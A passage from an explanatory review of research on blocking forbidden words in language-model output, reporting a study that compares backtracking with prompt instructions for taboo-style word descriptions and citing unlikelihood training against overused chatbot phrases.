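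Blocking also seemed to make the descriptions more informative. The researchers gave each description to another copy of the model and checked whether the target word's first token was among its ten most probable guesses. It was for 17.0% of descriptions written with backtracking, a form of blocking that deletes a forbidden word and tries again, and for 11.3% of those written from a prompt. With a different model guessing, the figures were 8.8% and 3.6%. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking leads to less obvious but more precise wording, while an instruction makes the wording overly cautious and vague.

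Some of that advantage may not be real, because the model broke the rules in up to 3.6% of the descriptions it wrote with backtracking, almost always by using the target word itself, which makes the word easy to guess. The guessers were also weak, missing the word more than four times out of five. The descriptions were limited to 30 words, and the study did not measure whether they resembled one another.

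None of these studies banned "I don't know" in a chatbot and then counted which phrase replaced it. The closest test in open conversation is the unlikelihood training by Li and colleagues, which penalised words that a chatbot overused.
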